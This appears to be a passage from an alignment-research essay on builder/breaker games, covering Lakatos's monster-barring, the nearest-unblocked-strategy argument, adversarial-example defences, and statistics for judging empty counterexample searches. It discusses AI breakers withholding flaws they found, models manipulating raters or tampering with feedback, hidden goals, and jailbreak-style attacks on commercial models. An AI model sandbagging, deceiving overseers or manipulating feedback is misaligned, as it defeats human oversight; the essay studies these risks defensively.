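The builder can keep a bad scheme too long or drop a good one too early. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski therefore treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a good plan, and each takes responsibility for avoiding one of these errors.

### Euler's formula and the solids that break it

Mathematicians have faced the same choices. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) sorted their responses by imagining a class that argues about Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

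The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. You have lost one face, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still stays the same.

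The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

A pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle takes away a face and nothing else. This refutes step 3 but not the formula, which still holds for the cube. The teacher patches the step by removing only triangles on the boundary, but the pupil finds an order of removal in which that fails too. The teacher's next version assumes that some suitable order exists, without saying how to find it.

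Other solids refute the formula itself:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two triangular pyramids joined along one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

**Monster-barring** means redefining terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. When the class sees the hollow cube, one pupil replies that a polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra, and each satisfies the formula. The joined pyramids form a single surface, so the pupil adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. The picture frame meets that condition too, so excluding it takes another definition. A classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would end the argument but make the formula worthless.

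A builder would be doing the same if they heard about the thief and the perfect fake and then said the scheme was only meant to protect what the camera can see. But some disputes over counterexamples are legitimate. ARC also excludes the reporter that says "banana" in 2022, but its reason applies to every scheme, and a builder can write the exclusion down before the search begins.

**Exception-barring** accepts the counterexample and narrows the claim. The formula now covers all polyhedra without hollows or tunnels. It is hard to know when the list of exceptions is complete. According to Lakatos, Simon Lhuilier published such a list in 1812–13, and the journal's editor thought it was complete. Twenty years later Johann Hessel added the joined pyramids.

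A more cautious pupil restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. The formula holds for them, but it also holds for an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), which the restriction leaves out. The pupil chose convexity because it seemed safe, without asking which part of the proof depended on it.

In **lemma-incorporation**, the class finds the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. If you cut a face out of the picture frame, you can't stretch the rest flat, so the class limits the formula to polyhedra that you can stretch flat after removing a face. These include the L-shaped block.

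The cube with a smaller cube on top meets that condition and still gives 3. It breaks step 2, because the exposed top of the large cube is a ring, and one cut from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two. The class therefore adds a second condition, that any diagonal must split a face in two.

ARC's first strategy for the vault, which trained the reporter on cases people understood, is an example from alignment. The human simulator was a counterexample to it. An exception-barring builder would restrict the scheme to thefts that people can notice, which would make it safe but nearly useless. A builder using lemma-incorporation would identify the faulty step, that a reporter with the right answers in training will be honest elsewhere, and turn it into a condition on the training data, which must include cases in which every dishonest reporter does worse than the honest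 one. The builder may not be able to meet this condition, but would know what to look for. ARC's second strategy, in which a person set traps for the observers, was in effect an attempt to meet it.

### Patches and the next-best strategy

Patching is especially risky when the scheme contains a search for high scores. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a wiki entry on an argument by Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary AI that tries to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that and it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it plans to invent a new one. When they penalise giving people any psychoactive drug, it considers building a separate machine to give the drugs, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin.

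After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and everything looks fine. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to change, and discovers it could alter people's brains directly.

Suppose the AI scores heroin at 90, cocaine at 89 and rubbish at 10. If the programmers penalize heroin by 100, cocaine becomes the highest-scoring option, although their reason for objecting to heroin applies equally to cocaine. The search moves to the best-scoring option outside the penalty, which is often very similar to the one they blocked.

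Training a model is also a search, so a builder can run into this even if no AI is planning anything. When ARC's builder penalised reporters that work with many predictors, the breaker made the smallest change to the old failure, a human simulator, that would avoid the penalty. The
new simulator would recognise one predictor and output nonsense for the rest.

Arbital gives noughts and crosses as an exception to the argument. If you forbid the centre square, you can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The problem arises when there are too many options to check and nobody can write down exactly what makes an option good. The entry recommends listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not.

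In a comment on the entry, Christiano largely agreed but drew a different lesson. A system that maximises an explicit score minus improvised penalties looked "totally doomed" to him, so he expected sensible researchers to work on other designs instead of patching that one. Both positions imply that a builder whose scheme has this form should replace it.

### Counterexamples that remove a whole family

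To replace an approach sensibly, a builder must first know how much of it the counterexample defeats. Demski therefore asks breakers to target the core of a proposal, with counterexamples that "rule out as many similar proposals as possible".

The example in Demski's essay applies to any attempt to teach an AI through feedback. Whatever people are trying to teach, the feedback also fits a model that has learned to predict the feedback process and aims for good ratings. Such a model might manipulate the people who rate it.

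One attempted repair, by Everitt and colleagues, lets people give feedback on hypothetical situations as well as the current one. They can then describe a situation in which the AI tampers with its feedback and rate it badly. This is progress, because an AI that gets feedback only on its present situation could never learn that tampering is wrong. But the breaker can adapt the counterexample by answering that the AI might try to manipulate the people in the hypothetical situation who do the judging.

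A short proof can sometimes replace a long series of such exchanges. Because the human simulator and the honest reporter give the same answers in training, no method whose loss depends only on those answers can guarantee the honest one. The builder can also see from the proof that a replacement needs either questions on which the reporters differ or a penalty that depends on something other than their answers.

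After accepting a counterexample, a builder can ask an AI breaker for the widest family of schemes that fails for the same reason. The answer is harder to check than the original counterexample, which needed only one situation, because showing that every scheme in the family fails requires a proof. Without one, the builder should treat the answer as a reason to try schemes outside the family first, rather than as an established result.

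### What happened to defences against adversarial examples

Machine-learning researchers have spent years repeatedly repairing classifiers' defences against adversarial examples, such as pictures with slightly altered pixels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. None of the nine had a mathematical guarantee, but their designers claimed they would work even if the attacker had full access to the classifier.

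Seven of the defences disrupted the attacker's usual calculation of how to change each pixel, without removing the weakness. For example, a defence might first pass the picture through a processing step whose output changes in jumps, so the calculation gives no useful direction. Because the processed picture looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the step as normal but calculated the direction as if it did nothing. With this and similar methods, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

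The most successful of the nine was adversarial training, which searches for pictures that fool the classifier and trains on them. The classifier still labelled 47% of pictures correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Several of the broken defences scored 0%, but 47% is still far from secure.

Researchers then began testing their defences against attacks designed specifically for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences that represented different ideas, nearly all of which had been tested this way. They broke all 13 using existing techniques, and most of the defences gave no extra protection. Many of the defenders had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

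One of the 13 defenses deliberately made the attacker's calculation useless, two years after the earlier study had shown why this doesn't work. The 2020 paper also concluded that nobody could automate the design of such attacks, but the AI agents tested by Carlini and colleagues have since partly disproved this.

Several defenders had combined their method with adversarial training, and many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a model trained against an attack that often misses its weaknesses won't resist a stronger attack. Similarly, a builder who keeps revising a scheme against one fixed critic selects for flaws that the critic misses.

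The problem remains open in 2026. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using publicly available models and a technique about ten years old. The pictures also fooled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or accept sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

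Patching has still helped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs, although it also calls adversarial training a "standard but flawed defense" and cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

Whether this counts as success depends on the standard. Making attacks take more effort helps a company that wants fewer people to misuse its chatbot. It doesn't help under the worst-case standard, or against an AI that can make the extra effort. The record is strong evidence against patches that only disrupt the latest attack. It is weaker evidence for giving up on a whole approach, since adversarial training also looked like endless patching and was the defence that lasted. Researchers could also run every defence and measure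 its accuracy. They can't do that with an alignment scheme on paper, so a bad patch to one could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Turner's case for persisting

Turner's objection to planning around speculative dangers is also a reason not to give up a scheme too easily. In the comments on Demski's essay, Turner complained that players end up exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

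Turner's example is a simple scheme that takes a model trained to predict and imitate data, then rewards it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. A breaker will object that the model might learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner conjectured that a model at this stage has a concept of diamonds but no detailed knowledge of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen motives connected with diamonds. Because acting on those motives already earns the reward, later training would be unlikely to create a motive connected with the training process.

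Turner granted that this might be wrong. But the disagreement is about what a particular kind of training does to a particular kind of model, which people can investigate. They could locate the concepts that influence the model's decisions before the rewards begin, and see which ones the rewards strengthen. Turner had often seen players conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work, when they could have asked under what conditions the model would learn to predict its feedback. A player who rules it out starts designing a complicated scheme to avoid a problem that basic reinforcement learning may not have.

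Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument. In Demski's view, the game is a search through many possible plans. A counterexample lowers the estimated value of one branch, and players should return to that branch if the others turn out worse. Players who treat every counterexample as final are playing badly.

In Demski's example of the probabilistic version of the game, a plan works if at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the chance is so small that the builder can ignore it.

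Demski accepted that if the breaker finds an assumption that people can test, the builder can test it next. Turner said this was most of the point, and conceded that the objection was to the game as people usually play it, not to the ideal version.

They still disagreed about how much an experiment can establish. Demski found Turner's conjecture reasonable for small networks, but suspected that a large enough network contains the beginnings of both motives from the start, so training has to favour the right one. Turner expected training to favour the diamond motive because it is simpler. Demski replied that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would basically solve the problem of hidden bad motives, but that nobody had made the argument work. Demski was also reluctant to draw conclusions about highly capable systems from today's models, comparing it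 to guessing the landscape beyond the next hill.

Turner's strongest point is that when an assumption is uncertain and an experiment to test it is easy to run, it makes little sense to abandon a simple scheme before running it. Demski's caution applies afterwards, if the result is good and the builder wants to rely on it for a much more capable system.

### Deciding whether a patch is worth keeping

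A builder can first check whether the patch addresses the cause of the failure. One way is to describe the cause without any detail from the counterexample, then ask the AI breaker for a different situation with the same cause. The happiness AI fails because its score ranks drugged people above contented ones. A ban on heroin leaves that ranking unchanged, so the breaker will immediately find another case. The defences that disrupted the attacker's calculation would also have failed this test.

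The next thing to examine is whether the patch adds an assumption. If a scheme needs several independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that they all hold falls as follows:

| Assumptions | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 48% |

The calculation is too pessimistic if the assumptions tend to be true together, for example because they all follow from one fact about training. It may also be too optimistic, because builders are likely to be overconfident in an assumption they have just invented to save a scheme. If an experiment convincingly confirms one of the five assumptions, the chance that all five are true rises from 59% to 66%.

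A patch can avoid new assumptions and still cost too much, as larger keys would have done for HAWK.

It also helps to list the counterexamples in order and see how they change. If the fifth is a variant of the first, as with the series of drugs, the builder has probably been patching single cases of a failure that affects a whole class. If each new counterexample needs stranger conditions or attacks a smaller detail, the scheme is probably improving. Demski considers a fiddly technical objection a good sign, since a breaker who could defeat the whole plan more directly should have done so. This is less reassuring when the breaker is an AI that may be holding back its best objection.

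A builder who drops a scheme should record which assumption or step failed and what evidence would reverse the decision. For example, if Turner's experiment showed that early rewards reliably strengthen the intended motive, researchers would have a reason to reconsider simple schemes they had rejected on theoretical grounds.

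## What it means when the AI finds no counterexample

If a builder keeps repairing a scheme, the AI breaker may eventually return nothing. There are four possible explanations:

1. The scheme is sound, so there was nothing to find.
2. The search was too weak. For example, ChatGPT refuted Goemans's conjecture only when its user asked a fourth time.
3. The AI shares a blind spot with the builder. If both learned about alignment from the same papers, they may both take the same false assumption for granted.
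4. The AI found a counterexample and withheld it.

An empty result is stronger evidence that a scheme is sound if the AI was likely to report any flaw that existed. Suppose a builder thinks a scheme has a 20% chance of being sound, and reviewers catch every false counterexample. If the AI reports a real flaw in 80% of unsound schemes, an empty result raises the chance that the scheme is sound to 56%. If the AI reports one in only 30% of unsound schemes, the chance rises to 26%.

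### Why an empty result takes more trust

People lose time on a false counterexample, but they can examine it. Even if they accept it by mistake, someone may later find the error and return to the scheme.

An AI that withholds a counterexample gives the builder the same answer as an honest AI that searched a sound scheme thoroughly and found none. The builder may not learn of the flaw until another breaker finds it or the scheme fails in use. If another breaker finds it, the builder can check whether the first AI notices the same kind of flaw in schemes where it has no obvious reason to hide it. If the first AI does, the builder should suspect that it withheld the original flaw.

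People can use counterexamples from an AI they don't trust, but if it reports none, that is only weak evidence that the scheme works until they have measured how well the AI searches for flaws. There are three ways to measure this, but all of them measure what the AI reports, not what it finds, so an AI that reports most flaws and deliberately hides a few could do well on all three.

### Planting flaws

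The simplest way to estimate the AI's recall is to put known flaws into a scheme and count how many it reports. A builder could do this by undoing earlier repairs, as long as the AI can't look up the original failures.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which a language model had to find flaws planted in 24 medical prediction models by querying them, without seeing how they worked. It audited each one three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, a recall of 96%. But the three runs on each prediction model always had the same outcome, so the 72 runs counted as only 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval for recall is wide, from 80% to 99%.

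The method assumes that planted flaws are as easy to find as real ones. In the medical test, the language model missed only one planted flaw, the smallest of those that reversed the effect of a risk factor. The flaws left in a scheme after several repairs are probably more like that one than like the ones it found. Planting also can't reveal a shared blind spot, because builders only plant flaws they can think of. Outsiders should therefore choose the flaws, and the AI should not be able to tell which schemes contain them.

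### Comparing two breakers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many in the next catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of flaws in an alignment scheme.

Suppose one breaker finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second breaker found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. Its 10 flaws then suggest a total of about 20:

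12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unknown.

This estimate assumes that the breakers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 40 flaws, but 20 of them depend on an idea that neither breaker has. The breakers search the other 20 independently and get the lists above. The estimate is again 20, so it leaves out every flaw that depends on the missing idea. If both breakers had been able to find any of the 40, they would have had only about 3 flaws in common, and the estimate would have been correct.

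The formula gives no answer if both breakers find nothing. A builder can still use it on earlier versions of the scheme, or on minor flaws, to see how thorough the breakers usually are.

People should do the calculation themselves. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which an AI had to estimate how many different documents a group of sources contained. The AI named capture-recapture as its method but scaled up from a small sample instead, without using the data it had already downloaded for finding duplicates.

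### Counting what appeared only once

With a single breaker, a builder can use the Good-Turing estimate. The chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-reading program, and each route through the program's code counted as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had appeared exactly once, so about one input in 142,000 should take a new route. After 24 hours, the estimate was one in 1.3 million. The program did not crash in a week of testing. Since any crash would have counted as a new kind, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a crash.

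A builder can estimate how likely an AI breaker is to try a new kind of attack by recording its failed attacks and sorting them by the assumption or step they target. Suppose 200 attempts all fail, and 6 kinds of attack appear only once. The chance that the next attempt is of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%. A successful attack would be of a new kind, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds should be no higher than that.

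The estimate assumes that the AI generates its next attempt the same way it generated the earlier ones. If the AI proposes the human simulator in all 200 attempts, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the search has covered almost nothing. If the AI reads its earlier attempts and avoids repeating them, nearly every kind appears once and the estimate is far too high.

Böhme notes that the statistics cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. Coverage feedback can make a fuzzer's progress hard to predict. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's method predicted that the share of code the fuzzer had reached would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing estimates significantly understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that use such feedback.

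### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from several companies should make a shared blind spot less likely, but it may help less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for size and company. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

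More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

The last figure is encouraging for counterexample searches, though some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses. If people can check a counterexample, they need only one breaker to find it. They should therefore check what each breaker reports, including counterexamples that the other models reject.

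Multiple-choice questions are only indirect evidence about alignment schemes, because overlooking a flaw is different from choosing a wrong answer. Before choosing breakers, a builder can at least test whether they make similar errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has a suitable measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one of them is wrong.

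Even a small chance that models share a blind spot can limit how much repeated searches tell us. Suppose a scheme has a flaw, and there is a 10% chance that it is of a kind no current model can find. Otherwise, each search has an even chance of finding it. A single search then misses the flaw 55% of the time. Treating ten searches as independent gives a 0.25% chance that they all miss it. The real chance is about 10%, and further searches with the same kind of model will hardly reduce it.

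### Correlated errors in automated alignment research

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that errors like these could mislead people about a whole programme of automated alignment research. In the programme they describe, each generation of AI agents helps work out whether the next one is safe. People or agents combine the results to estimate the probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

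Nobody can measure that probability directly, so someone has to judge how much each experiment reveals about it and how much the experiments depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard to supervise because human opinion about them is systematically flawed. They give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent is safe. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, they could all be wrong together. The combined estimate would then be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper were correct.

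Errors can be correlated because the AI agents share training data and often weights, the human reviewers share biases, and the research relies on shared methods and assumptions. Scientists usually correct shared errors eventually, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. But people who trust a wrong safety estimate might release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

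Bowkis and colleagues treat sabotage as a separate problem and set it aside, so their remedies are not meant to deal with withheld findings.

One remedy is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones, but people can't confirm this unless they can judge the new tests. Another remedy is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate. Some of the parts will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods can't reliably combine probabilities that depend on each other.

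Another suggestion is to borrow a method from safety engineers, who map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. A builder could do this for searches that found no counterexample by recording which models, instructions and assumptions the searches shared.

### More hopeful views

Leike had been more hopeful in January. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests making up for an AI's poor research judgement by letting it try many ideas, filtering the results, and having it replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication works well against random errors, but not against a blind spot. In the medical test, repeating an audit never changed whether the model found the flaw.

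A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argued that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that research by a few closely related models would lack these safeguards. The commenter added that people can't find and check all the small judgements that go into research. Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could change the agents' instructions to avoid such errors. He also thought that most of the small judgements matter little. His answer is reasonable for errors that people can recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors that people can't recognise.

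Two members of that group, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its own alignment research. It intends to check a model's work with a model from another family, and to use both theory and experiments to filter out false progress. A proof and an experiment usually fail for different reasons, so combining them probably protects against a shared blind spot better than using two language models does. Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, and says its proofs will cover only simplified cases.

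### Testing the people

An AI can also find a real counterexample that the reviewers wrongly reject. The builder should therefore distinguish a search that returned nothing from one whose results the reviewers all rejected.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a blind test in which AI safety researchers receive faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without being told about the faults. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find subtler ones. The proposal's author now thinks the test mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might. In the closest existing study, by Marks and colleagues, several teams investigated a model that had been tampered with.

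Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. To adapt this for an AI breaker, the organisers could mix real but unpublished counterexamples with spurious ones and count how many of the real ones the reviewers accept.

### What a builder can cite

A builder can reasonably cite an empty search as evidence if they describe the search and its measured limits. A statement might read:

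> In November, two AIs from different companies made 400 attempts to refute version 6 of our scheme, under the attached rules. They reported nine counterexamples, and reviewers rejected all nine for the attached reasons. The AIs also found 17 of the 20 flaws that an outside group had planted in altered versions of the scheme (95% interval 64–95%). Eight of the 400 attempts used a kind of attack that no other attempt used, so we expect about 2% of further attempts like these to try something new. We don't know how often the two AIs miss the same flaws, or whether they withheld anything.

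The 2% applies only to the next attempt by the same breakers, so the builder shouldn't conclude that the scheme is 98% likely to be safe. Under the worst-case standard, the search shows only that these breakers didn't refute the scheme. That can be a good reason to try the scheme on a small model, where a failure would do little harm, but it doesn't justify using it on an AI that could deceive its overseers.

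A statement that the AI found no counterexample should also give the date of the search, because a later search may find one. HAWK withstood years of public review before an AI broke it. A builder should repeat the search whenever a much stronger breaker becomes available, and should show the new breaker the record of failed attacks only after it has made its own attempt.
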